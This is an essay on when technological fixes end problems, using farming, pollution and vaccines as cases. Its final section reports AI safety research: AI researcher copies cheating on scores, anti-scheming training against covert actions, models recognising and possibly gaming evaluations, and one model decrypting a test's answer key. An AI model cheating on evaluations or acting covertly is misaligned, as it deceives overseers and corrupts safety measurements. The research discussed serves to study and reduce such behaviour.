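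Brazil looks like an example. *The Brazilian Green Revolution* reports that the planted area grew from 28.7 million hectares in 1960 to 59.8 million in 2006, as farmers took up new seeds, fertiliser and machines. Cheap credit and new roads also contributed, but much of the land would have been of little use for crops if agronomists had not learned to treat the acid soils of the Cerrado, a vast savanna, and to breed soybeans for the tropics.

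This creates a difficulty for the manifesto. Its signatories observe that most wild places have survived because nobody had found an economic use for them. A technology that supplies the use removes the protection. Nor is Brazil unusual. Rudel and colleagues (2009) compared national records and found that yields and cropland most often rose together, while countries seldom combined higher yields with less cropland. (Population and incomes were rising too, so cropland might have grown even more without the higher yields.)

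Pinker notes that deforestation in the Amazon then fell by four-fifths between 2004 and 2013. Soybean production kept growing in those years, but the government had begun to police clearing by satellite, and from 2006 the big traders refused soybeans from newly cleared forest. Clearing rose again when enforcement weakened. After the government restored enforcement, the loss fell to 5,796 square kilometres in the year to July 2025, the lowest in 11 years. Higher yields made it possible to protect the forest without reducing the harvest, but the government and traders still had to act to protect it. Burney and colleagues agree that intensification needs conservation policy alongside it.

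The manifesto's signatories also agree, and hope people will form a deeper emotional connection to wild places. *An Ecomodernist Mishmash*, written by supporters of shrinking the economy, asks how city dwellers will form one if they have less and less contact with nature. The worry seems overdone, since conservation movements have drawn many of their members from cities.

### Nitrogen

Crops take up only part of the nitrogen that farmers apply. Rain washes some of the rest into rivers and the sea, where it feeds algae. When the algae die, bacteria break them down and use up the oxygen in the water, so fish leave or suffocate. Soil microbes also turn a little of the nitrogen into nitrous oxide, which destroys ozone and warms the climate about 270 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

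*An assessment of the linkages between GM crop biotechnology and climate change* cites the ecologist David Tilman's calculation that nitrogen fertiliser use rose 6.87-fold over 35 years while world food production doubled. By the end, each tonne of food took about 3.4 times as much fertiliser. Much of the increase was wasted. Lassaletta and colleagues (2014) estimated that harvested crops contained 68% of the nitrogen added to cropland in the early 1960s, but half a century later they contained only 47%.

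The climate argument also depends on how much land higher yields save. Burney and colleagues found that the carbon saved by not clearing land far outweighed the extra emissions from fertiliser. If they greatly overestimated the land saved, the fertiliser emissions would cancel a larger share of the benefit.

The Huesemanns argue that side effects are unavoidable because everything in nature is connected, and unpredictable because nobody can trace all the connections. Nitrogen fertiliser supports the first claim but not the second, since scientists have understood the pollution it causes for decades and know how to reduce it. Between 2005 and 2015, advisers in China worked with about 21 million small farmers to match fertiliser to what their crops needed. Cui and colleagues (2018) reported that yields rose by about 11% while nitrogen use fell by 15% to 18%.

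The Huesemanns argue more convincingly that the benefits of a technology come quickly and go to its users, while the harm comes later and falls on other people. A farmer in Iowa who spreads too much fertiliser loses a little money, but the pollution harms fishermen in Louisiana. In 2001 American officials set a goal of shrinking the oxygen-starved "dead zone" in the Gulf of Mexico to 5,000 square kilometres by 2015. They later moved the deadline to 2035. In the summer of 2025 the zone covered about 11,400 square kilometres, which was smaller than in most years. The manifesto's third step is right about what technology can do, but farmers will not cut this pollution much unless someone pays or forces them to.

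### Hunger as a technical problem

Critics also charge that technological fixes redefine social problems as technical ones, and the Green Revolution is one of their best cases. Many people go hungry because they are too poor to buy food or have no land to grow it on. The economist Amartya Sen argued that this was true even in the Bengal famine of 1943, when food supplies were not exceptionally low. A plant breeder who treats hunger as a grain shortage leaves land ownership and wages unchanged. Some officials welcomed this. When William Gaud, the head of America's foreign aid agency, popularised the term "Green Revolution" in 1968, he contrasted it with a violent red revolution. *The Brazilian Green Revolution* adds that economic inequality generally grew as countries adopted the new methods.

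The charge is partly right. UN agencies estimated in 2025 that about 673 million people went hungry in 2024, although the world grew enough food for everyone. But poor people spend much of their income on food, so cheaper grain helps them even without reform. In *Two blades of grass*, Gollin, Worm Hansen and Wingender compared places that benefited from the new varieties at different times and to different degrees. They estimate that delaying these varieties by ten years would have left average incomes in the developing world 17% lower in 2010.

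They also found that higher yields slowed population growth, and that the delay would have added 223 million people by 2010. At least for this period, that counts against the step in DeFries's cycle in which more food leads to more people. The new seeds reduced hunger but did not end it. Politicians who used them as a reason to avoid land reform deserve criticism, but smaller harvests would not have made poor families better off.

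### Adding up the later problems

An ecomodernist can accept that every fix causes new problems, as long as they keep getting smaller. In the terms of the first section, *m*, which measures the problems that each fix leaves behind, has to stay below 1. If the original problem has size 1 and *m* is the same in every round, the total over all rounds is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*).

If *m* is one half, the total approaches 2 as the series continues. If *m* is 0.9, it approaches 10. New problems keep appearing, but their total size is limited. The substitutes for CFCs look like a series of this kind, at least on present evidence about the acid they leave behind. Ellul's thesis and ecomodernism can therefore both fit the same history, because Ellul pointed to the number of new problems and ecomodernists add up their size.

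However, the sum leaves out upkeep, and high yields need a lot of it. Farmers have to buy fertiliser every season. Breeders have to replace varieties as diseases adapt, so some of their work only maintains yields already achieved. In 1998, for example, scientists in Uganda found a strain of stem rust that could attack wheat carrying a resistance gene that breeders had used worldwide.

The table below uses invented figures. Harm starts at 100, and each fix halves what remains but adds 5 units of upkeep every year from then on.

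| Fixes so far | Remaining yearly harm | Yearly upkeep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| 4 | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 100 | 100 |

Each new problem is half the size of the last, yet after twenty fixes the yearly burden has returned to its starting level. The burden is lowest after the fourth fix. The fifth would remove about 3 units of harm but add 5 of upkeep, so people who compared the two would reject it.

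Ellul thought a technical society would adopt any method that works. The ecomodernist argument depends on his being wrong, and sometimes he has been. For example, the United States ended routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, five years before the last natural case, because the vaccine had become more dangerous to Americans than the disease.

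## What separated the fixes that ended from those that did not

Smallpox vaccination could stop, but Panama has to keep breeding sterile flies and chemists have to keep looking for new antibiotics. In December 2008, Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, and Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia University, published three rules in *Nature* for judging in advance which problems suit a technological fix. Their rules are the best-known attempt to do this.

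### The rules of Sarewitz and Nelson

The wording below follows Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, with the explanations shortened.

1. The technology must largely embody the relationship of cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine does nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, so the nurse who gives it need not know any immunology.
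2. People must be able to assess its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. A vaccinated child either catches measles or doesn't.
3. Research is most likely to contribute decisively when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson drew the rules from a contrast between two well-studied practices, vaccinating children and teaching them to read. Vaccines work reliably even within what they called "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system", according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. They found that no method of teaching reading had remained dominant, and no compelling evidence that teaching it had become more effective over a century. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, adds that the best way to teach reading depends heavily on the setting. Much of the skill lies with the teacher, and a method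 that works in one classroom may fail in another with different children or a different teacher.

The third rule is that researchers do best when they start from something that already works, even if nobody knows why. Jenner's vaccine came from folk wisdom about cowpox, and Nelson (2007) points out in *How Medical Know-how Progresses* that doctors used vaccines for many years before anyone understood how they worked. Once there was a vaccine, manufacturers could change one thing at a time, for instance by freeze-drying it, and see whether it still protected people. Reading research has no comparable technology to improve in this way.

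Many reading researchers would call the contrast exaggerated. An American expert panel had already concluded in 2000 that systematic phonics, which teaches children the sounds that letters stand for, helps them learn to read. Mississippi passed a reading law in 2013, and its nine- and ten-year-olds rose from near the bottom of the national rankings to ninth place in 2024. But the state had to retrain teachers, send coaches into schools and make weak readers repeat a year. This fits Sarewitz and Nelson's argument that progress is much harder when knowledge is not embodied in a device, because people have to apply it through training, incentives and organisation.

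Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, argue that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technological progress. Chance can spoil a project that satisfies all of them. And Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no body of theory to guide him and no standard device to improve. They suggest using the rules to screen out poor options. Experts would score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a formula would combine the three scores, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, into one. They require, among other things, that a zero on any rule makes the total zero. Multiplying the scores is a simple way to meet their conditions:

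*F* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃.

A technology that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.08 overall, although its average is 0.63, so one serious weakness is enough to rule it out. That is sensible for screening, but it fits poorly with the paper's own example of Volta's battery. The formula would have rejected the battery if Volta scored zero on either of the rules he broke.

Sarewitz and Nelson also applied the rules to climate change. Hill reports that they recommended concentrating research on machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, ahead of low-carbon energy. That now looks like a poor choice. Solar panels cost less than a tenth of what they did in 2008, and wind and solar power supplied about 15% of the world's electricity in 2024. In the early 2020s all the air-capture plants in the world removed only about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while people emitted more than 35 billion.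 The rules may be sound but misapplied, since a solar panel also has a standard core and an obvious measure of success. But other people will also misapply them if Sarewitz and Nelson did.

### What the rules leave out

Tetraethyl lead passes all three tests. It acted directly on the cause of knock, anyone could measure the result as an octane number, and it improved an engine and a fuel that were already standard. CFCs also pass, since they made existing refrigerators safe in a way that every owner could appreciate, and so does penicillin. Yet tetraethyl lead and CFCs did worldwide harm, and bacteria became resistant to penicillin within a few years.

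Sarewitz and Nelson were advising governments on where research money would bring quick results. Their rules help predict whether a fix will arrive and work, but were not meant to predict whether it will keep working, what harm it will do, or whether people will ever be able to stop using it.

The six questions in the table are meant for that purpose. They come from comparing the cases in the earlier sections, not from Sarewitz and Nelson or any other published scheme.

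| Question | Smallpox vaccination | Antibiotics | Removing lead from petrol | Replacing CFCs | Sterile screwworm flies | Higher farm yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the target adapt? | No | Yes | No | No | Not so far | Yes, crop diseases do |
| Is there one cause that people can remove? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, a list of gases | Only region by region | No |
| Is success measurable? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yields are, land spared hardly |
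| Does the substitute share the dangerous property? | No substitute | New drugs share the weakness | Mostly not | In part, at first | No substitute | In part, since fertiliser also harms wildlife |
| Does anyone gain by undoing the fix? | Only an attacker | No | Hardly anyone, on the roads | Yes, some foam makers | Cattle smugglers, indirectly | Yes, people who clear land |
| Must it run for ever? | No | Yes | No | Enforcement must, for a long time | Yes, while South America has the fly | Yes |
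| Outcome | Bounded success | Treadmill | Close to bounded success | Heading for bounded success | Maintained success until 2023 | Maintained success, with a treadmill in plant breeding |

Bacteria and crop diseases are the only targets in the table against which people have to keep inventing new fixes, and both evolve. But whether a target can adapt depends on the fix as well as the target. The measles virus mutates quickly, for example, yet it has not escaped its vaccine. A planner should therefore ask whether the target can adapt to the specific fix being considered.

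A source of harm that the fix cannot reach goes with permanent upkeep. The screwworm gives the cleanest comparison, because the same technique could end in Libya, which had no infested neighbours, but not in Panama, which has one. (The question about running for ever comes close to asking for the outcome itself. To answer it in advance, one has to ask where the harm could come back from if everyone stopped work.)

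A substitute that shares the dangerous property of what it replaces seems to delay success but not prevent it, as with HCFCs and HFCs. If someone gains by undoing the fix, inspectors have to keep looking for violations, which is why the ban on CFCs needs more policing than the ban on leaded petrol.

Measurability hardly separates the cases, since all of them have at least partly measurable results. It still mattered within individual cases, for example in certifying that smallpox was gone and in tracing the illegal CFC-11. Pielke notes that success can obscure a fix's benefits, since people who have never seen polio find it harder to see what the vaccine does for them. This is harmless once the work is finished but dangerous when the work has to continue, as the closure of the spare screwworm plants showed.

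The pattern rests on only six cases, so it could be a coincidence. If the answers to each question were coin tosses, the chance that a given question would separate the three successes that are bounded, or nearly so, from the other three cases would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32, counting a perfect match in either direction. With six questions, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (31/32)⁶, or about 17%. These questions were more likely than coin tosses to fit the outcomes because they were chosen with the outcomes known. The pattern still needs to be tested on a case that wasn't used to form it.

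### Sulphur dioxide from American power stations

When a power station burns coal, the sulphur in it turns into sulphur dioxide (SO₂). In the air, the gas forms sulphuric acid, which falls as acid rain, and fine sulphate particles, which people breathe in. The American effort to reduce SO₂ did not influence the questions, but it is not a blind test of them because the emissions records are public.

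Electricity companies could adapt to limits on SO₂, though the gas itself could not. Federal standards in the 1970s limited the concentration of SO₂ in the air near the ground. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) recounts that companies met these standards partly by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high. The chimneys cleaned up the local air by sending the gas higher, and it came down tens or hundreds of miles away as acid rain. This was the kind of escalation Ellul described. Companies could meet the standards without emitting any less because the standards limited concentrations near the ground rather than total emissions.

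Two better fixes were available. A scrubber sprays the exhaust with a slurry of ground limestone, which captures the sulphur as gypsum:

SO₂ + CaCO₃ + ½O₂ + 2H₂O → CaSO₄·2H₂O + CO₂

Removing each tonne of SO₂ uses about 1.6 tonnes of limestone and produces 2.7 tonnes of gypsum and 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Some of the gypsum can go into plasterboard. The operator has to keep buying limestone, running pumps and carting away the gypsum for as long as the station burns the same coal.

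The other fix was to burn coal with less sulphur. A tonne of Illinois coal with 3% sulphur produces about 60 kg of SO₂, since the gas weighs twice as much as the sulphur it contains. A tonne from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana, with perhaps 0.4% sulphur, produces 8 kg. The western coal gives less heat, so a power station needs about 1.4 tonnes of it to replace a tonne of Illinois coal, which brings the total to about 11 kg.

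The answers to the six questions are mixed. The problem has one main cause, in a few thousand known places, and instruments in the chimney can measure it. But low-sulphur coal still contains some sulphur, a company saves money by running its scrubber less, and a scrubber has to run as long as the station does. Based on the pattern in the table, the fix should be a maintained success at stations that keep burning coal, with a risk of backsliding when enforcement weakens, and a bounded success only where a station closes.

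In 1990 Congress set out to cut yearly SO₂ emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. Generating units had to hold one permit, called an allowance, for every ton they emitted. The rule covered the 263 dirtiest units from 1995 and about 3,200 units from 2000. The government gave the allowances away and let companies trade them or save them for later. The scheme capped total tons, whereas the limit on lead in petrol was a ratio, so a company could not gain allowances by producing more electricity. The government fined companies $2,000 for each excess ton, monitors measured chimney emissions continuously, and nearly everyone complied.

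| Year | SO₂ from US power stations, million tons |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 15.9 |
| 2004 | 10.2 |
| 2010 | 5.2 |
| 2019 | 0.97 |
| 2024 | 0.60 |
| 2025 | 0.71 |

According to Schmalensee and Stavins, emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004 although coal stations generated 25% more electricity. Emissions per unit of coal power therefore roughly halved. According to EPA's *Power Plant Data Highlights* (2025), emissions fell by another 88% between 2010 and 2024, while coal generation dropped by nearly two-thirds as gas, wind and solar power replaced it. Emissions per unit of coal power also dropped by about two-thirds, so closures and cleaner operation contributed about equally to the later decline.

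The trading scheme deserves less credit than it usually gets. Schmalensee and Stavins estimate that it cut emissions for 15% to 90% less than rules prescribing particular equipment would have cost. But much of the saving came from an unrelated reform. Laws of 1976 and 1980 let American railways set their own freight rates, which fell sharply, so western coal was already becoming a better buy before the scheme began. Court rulings and new regulations later made the allowance market collapse. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* describes several other programmes that now cover the same emissions, including an interstate pollution rule and the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards.

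EPA (2025) compared coal stations in 2009 and 2024 and found none with a large increase in SO₂, which it defined by thresholds for both rate and tonnage. In 2025, however, national emissions rose 18%, from about 597,000 to 705,000 tons, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Air Pollution Spikes As Trump Doubles Down On Coal Power*. The increase of 108,000 tons is about what one station, Keystone in Pennsylvania, had cut since 2009.

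Part of the rise came from burning more coal. *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026), from the federal energy statistics agency EIA, reports that demand for electricity rose and coal supplied a larger share of it. But the campaign group NRDC found that SO₂ rose faster than coal generation, so the average unit of coal power was dirtier than the year before. In NRDC's *Coal Pollution Spiked After Trump Administration’s “Free Pass to Pollute”*, emissions rose by 24%, or 71,000 tons, at the 71 plants that sought and received a presidential exemption from the mercury and toxics standards, and by about 13% at the rest. The exempted plants account for about two-thirds of the increase. This doesn't prove that the exemptions caused it, because the plants that applied may already have differed from the others, and NRDC concedes that the increase may not be directly connected to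 those standards. E&E News' *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* reports that EPA is preparing to dismantle rules that would have cut coal pollution further.

The prediction was fairly accurate. Emissions crept up at stations that still burn coal, as expected when a fix depends on continued enforcement and enforcement weakens, while closed stations stayed at zero. Even after the rise, total emissions were about 96% below their 1990 level.

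The benefits were harder to foresee. In 1990, people could measure SO₂ emissions but did not know which harm they mainly caused. Schmalensee and Stavins put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefits came from people inhaling fewer fine particles, and most of the evidence that these particles kill people came after Congress had acted. Lakes and forests, which the law was meant to save, recovered much more slowly than scientists had expected.

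### The warming that sulphate had masked

The questions also did not cover a side effect of cutting SO₂ emissions. Sulphate particles cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and making clouds brighter. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that SO₂ from all human sources was lowering global temperatures by about half a degree Celsius, with a wide margin of error. The effect is stronger near the source. Leibensperger and colleagues calculated in 2012 that American particle pollution had cooled the central and eastern United States by 0.5 to 1°C between 1970 and 1990. As companies cleaned up their chimneys, the region lost most of this cooling, which had been offsetting warming from greenhouse gases.

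If the rise of mpox counts against the way smallpox vaccination ended, the lost cooling should count against this fix. That holds even though scrubbers add only a little carbon dioxide and the warming comes mainly from greenhouse gases that people were emitting anyway.

Keeping the pollution would still have been a poor way to hold temperatures down. Sulphate stays in the lower atmosphere for only about a week, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries and accumulates. To go on cancelling the warming, companies would have had to emit more SO₂ every decade, and more people would have died from breathing it. Some scientists now propose releasing sulphur in the stratosphere, where particles last a year or more, so that much less of it would produce similar cooling. If governments did that because the air below had become cleaner, Ellul's followers could fairly claim the whole sequence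 as an example of one technological fix leading to another.

Both mpox and the masked warming appeared after people stopped doing something that had a hidden benefit. None of the six questions would have revealed either problem, so anyone who uses them should also find out what other problems the old practice was suppressing.

### Famous successes are a selected sample

The table includes smallpox, lead and CFCs because successful fixes made them famous. Sarewitz has made a similar complaint about his own best example, vaccines. In *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), he called them "an exception, not an exemplar", because few other technologies do so much good so quickly and so plainly. He contrasted them with masks, whose benefit depends on the material, the wearer and the room, and which scientists were still uncertain about after a century of study.

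Vaccines are a selected group, since people tend to forget the ones that researchers failed to make. In *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation*, Yaqub (2015) looked at HIV and 33 other diseases, including some that have no vaccine. HIV had a lucrative potential market, a high public profile and almost $1 billion a year in research money, yet most scientists did not expect an effective vaccine in the foreseeable future. A lack of money or political will cannot explain that failure. Yaqub argues that much of the difference between diseases depends on whether researchers can safely experiment on people and whether some animal catches the disease in a similar enough way to stand in for them. HIV researchers could not safely experiment on people and had no such animal.

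Examples chosen because they succeeded cannot show how often fixes succeed. Suppose engineers adopt 1,000 fixes and 50 of them end the problem they were meant to solve. A historian who writes about the three best could write the same book if 5 or 500 had done so.

Cases chosen by their outcome can't show how often fixes end, but they can still help show which conditions matter. Doctors often study lung cancer by comparing how many people smoked in a group with the disease and a group without it. They can't learn from this how common lung cancer is, because they decided how many patients to include, but they can still learn that smoking matters. Comparing fixes that ended with fixes that did not works the same way, although six cases are very few and nobody chose them at random.

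Choosing famous cases distorts the question about measurement more than the others. A fix whose results nobody could measure would never have become famous as a success or a failure. Every case in the table therefore has a measurable result, so the table cannot show how much measurement helps. The sulphur dioxide case has the same problem, because economists made it famous as a triumph of emissions trading. A fairer sample would be every pollutant that one government regulated in a given decade.

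### How much of the credit belongs to policy?

None of these fixes spread on merit alone. The WHO ran the smallpox campaign, courts upheld limits on lead, and a treaty restricted CFCs. Hight and Norbisrath (2021) argue in *The social nature of technology fixes* that technological fixes are fundamentally about social issues. A sceptic could go further and say that the technology gets credit for what governments did.

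One way to find out is to imagine each policy without the technology, and each technology without the policy.

| Case | Policy without the technology | Technology without the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Isolation of patients, with no vaccine for their contacts | Vaccine in rich countries, epidemics elsewhere |
| Lead in petrol | Lower-compression engines that use more fuel | Lead stays, because it is cheaper |
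| CFCs | Fewer spray cans, but a hard choice over refrigeration | Substitutes stay in the laboratory |
| Screwworm | Endless inspection of animals | No rancher breeds flies for the neighbours |
| Farm yields | Protected forests and dearer food | Cheap food, but more clearing in places like Brazil |
| Sulphur dioxide | Less coal power | Some western coal, few scrubbers |

The right-hand column rests on better evidence, because in several cases the technology was available before the policy. Smallpox vaccine existed for 170 years before the Intensified Programme without ending the disease, refiners had alternatives to lead from the start, and costlier refrigerants had no market while CFCs were on sale. In all these cases, the technology did far less alone than it did with the policy.

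The entries in the left-hand column rely more on guesswork. Smallpox patients became infectious only once they fell ill, so isolation alone could stop a small outbreak. But a campaign without the vaccine would probably have failed, because teams could not have protected anyone already exposed, and several national programmes barely succeeded even with it.

Lead is very different, because carmakers could have lowered the compression ratio without any new source of octane. By the idealised formula in the section on lead, going from 8 to 7 loses about 4% of the work from each litre of fuel. That loss is small next to the harm lead was doing, so a ban would have been worthwhile even without new technology. Better refining made the ban cheaper and therefore easier to pass.

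Policy deserves most of the credit for the end of leaded petrol, while ending smallpox needed both policy and technology. When success needs both, there is no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose the technology alone would have achieved 20% of the result and the policy alone 10%. Adding the technology to the policy then contributes the other 90%, and adding the policy to the technology contributes the other 80%. These add up to 170% because both include the 70% that only the combination could achieve. People who claim that a fix was "really" political or "really" technical are often counting only one of these two contributions.

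The columns are also less independent than they look, because governments often pay for the technology. USDA scientists developed the sterile fly, and Sarewitz points out that the US government supported COVID-19 vaccines at every stage, from the basic science to a guaranteed market. Policy can also improve a technology after its invention. Schmalensee and Stavins report that the SO₂ scheme gave companies a reason to find cheaper ways of cutting emissions.

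Whether a fix needs a law depends largely on who benefits from adopting it. A patient who takes an antibiotic gets better, and a farmer who plants a better variety grows more wheat, so antibiotics and improved varieties spread with little compulsion. A power station owner who installs a scrubber pays for cleaner air in another state, so almost nobody does it voluntarily. The fixes that spread easily have not ended. Of the fixes in the table, antibiotics and higher yields needed the least persuasion and have the most persistent upkeep, though with so few cases this may be coincidence.

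In the successful cases, the technology reduced how much people had to agree on. Sarewitz and Nelson wrote, in a passage Pielke quotes, that a good fix solves the problem while letting people keep the different values that block other solutions. Removing lead from gasoline did not require refiners to care about children's intelligence or drivers to drive less. The SO₂ law had to change what happened at about 3,200 generating units, not the habits of everyone who used electricity. Vaccines require more agreement, because each person has to accept one. Axios' *COVID vaccines show the promise — and limits — of technofixes* (2021) made this point about the pandemic, when millions of people refused vaccines that worked very well. The smallpox campaign met refusals too, but vaccinators had to persuade only the few households around each patient, not every household in a province, and those few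 could see the disease for themselves.

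## AI safety problems tested against the same conditions

The six questions in the previous section came from comparing diseases, pollutants, pests and crops. Problems in artificial intelligence (AI) are a useful test of those questions because they weren't used to form them. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already rely on technological fixes, and people in the field disagree about whether they will always need new ones. Much of this work is called alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend.

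### Training away known misbehaviour

Researchers have standard tests for some common kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief or making claims that a source doesn't support. Developers can usually reduce such behaviour with further training, but finding a good method takes researchers a long time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has therefore tried using AI to find such methods. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an early version of this approach, which reduced several failures, including flattery and political bias.

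Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, social bias and leaking private information. For each, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the research literature, proposed a training method and submitted its code to a monitor, which was also Claude. If the monitor approved, the copy trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result and shared it with the other copies so they could learn from it. The copies never saw the test questions and could not use answers written by a stronger model. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

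On each test, they measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

If training raises a model's score on an honesty test from 0.60 to 0.92, it closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score. A method's overall result for each misbehaviour was the geometric mean of its results on three to five tests, so it could not win by doing well on one test alone. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests but 5% on a third gets 32% overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 55%.

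Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. For all ten misbehaviours, the leading method also improved results on a test that the search had not used. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method, did worse than the AI on all seven problems they tried. That comparison favours the AI, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. The AI cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 that Chen and colleagues paid each researcher.

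For a single finished model, this could be a bounded success, since the training stays in the model and nobody has to repeat it every year. But companies keep replacing their models. Under the first section's test of merely repeating last year's work, they would use last year's training method on this year's model. If that worked, the fix would be a maintained success. The results on larger models are modest evidence that it might, though these models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones are thought to be. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvement survives extensive further training on other tasks.

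A second experiment came closer to what a company would do. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and, in about 60 hours, found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap. The version Anthropic released closed 72%. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten listed problems.

The list of ten misbehaviours matters because fixing one can worsen another, which would be a regrettable substitution. In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made one of the ten significantly worse, but they could not rule out methods that worsened a misbehaviour nobody had thought to test.

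The automated researchers also needed monitoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model, which could score higher by chance. In others it copied the format of a test or disguised a forbidden step. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that an AI more intent on high scores might hide its cheating better. They suggest training the automated researchers to be easier to monitor. Ellul would have recognised this sequence, in which developers train a model with methods found by an AI, monitor that AI, and then train it to make the monitoring easier. So far, though, the later problems look much smaller than the first.

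Deliberate concealment is harder to train away, because a model that hides its actions may also hide them during tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen and colleagues. They gave OpenAI's o3 model written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming, and trained it to reason about the rules before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. They could not rule out that o3 behaved better partly because it recognized it was being tested.

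### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on during it. American regulators announced in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. A language model could likewise pass a safety test by detecting it and behaving differently, even if nobody planned this.

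Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. Their measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

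This trend is less clear than it looks, because Anthropic's lowest-scoring model also belonged to its smallest and cheapest line. The style of the text also mattered, since every model judged sessions written by one version of Claude to be the most like real use. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not check for one unprompted, and may not behave differently if it detects one.

A model that doesn't mention being tested may also still have noticed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In each, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test questions from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored zero for showing awareness of a test. These scores depend on the scale used. Between 3% and 6% of the responses from trained versions of one model family,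 Olmo, scored above zero on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with between 57% and 67% on a scale from 0 to 100.

Researchers disagree about whether recognising a test changes what a model does. Schoen and colleagues altered o3's written reasoning and found that the model took fewer covert actions when the reasoning mentioned a test and more when it did not. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which similar changes to open models' reasoning had at most small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that recognising a test and behaving differently are only weakly linked, although it examined the behaviour in depth in just one model.

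Recognising tests could make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation for real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 10% × 0.8, or 8%. If it recognises 80%, the measured rate is 2%. The measured rate has fallen by three-quarters, although the model's behaviour in real use has not changed. The 20% and 80% shares match figures in an Anthropic report cited by Li and colleagues, which found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested 20% of the time early in its training and 80% by the end.

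On the same assumptions, recognition alone could explain the fall from 13% to 0.4% only if the share of tests that o3 failed to recognise shrank by 97%. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but nobody can say how much. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because its output so often mentioned that it was being tested.

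Measurements of AI safety are in doubt because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. The earlier cases gave little warning of this difficulty, since taking a blood sample does not lower the lead in a child's blood.

Regulators responded to the Volkswagen scandal partly by testing cars on the road. Researchers at OpenAI have proposed a similar approach for AI: take real conversations, remove the last answer and have a new model write another. Li and colleagues found that these conversations still contain traces of the original model, even when they replaced nine messages. More realistic tests will help, but newer models may also be better at detecting them, so for now each improvement looks likely to require another. Russell Coleman of Anthropic reached a similar view after Claude Opus 4.6 identified the web research test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It did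 so on only two of 1,266 questions, but Coleman concluded that keeping tests secure would be a continuing contest.

### Safeguards against misuse

Some people use models to do harm. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. Unlike bacteria, which depend on chance mutations, attackers can deliberately look for weaknesses in a new safeguard and tell others what they find.

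The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study also made a model better at refusing disguised harmful requests. But the tests used disguises researchers already knew. A good score shows that a safeguard works against known tricks, much as penicillin worked against the bacteria doctors encountered in 1946.

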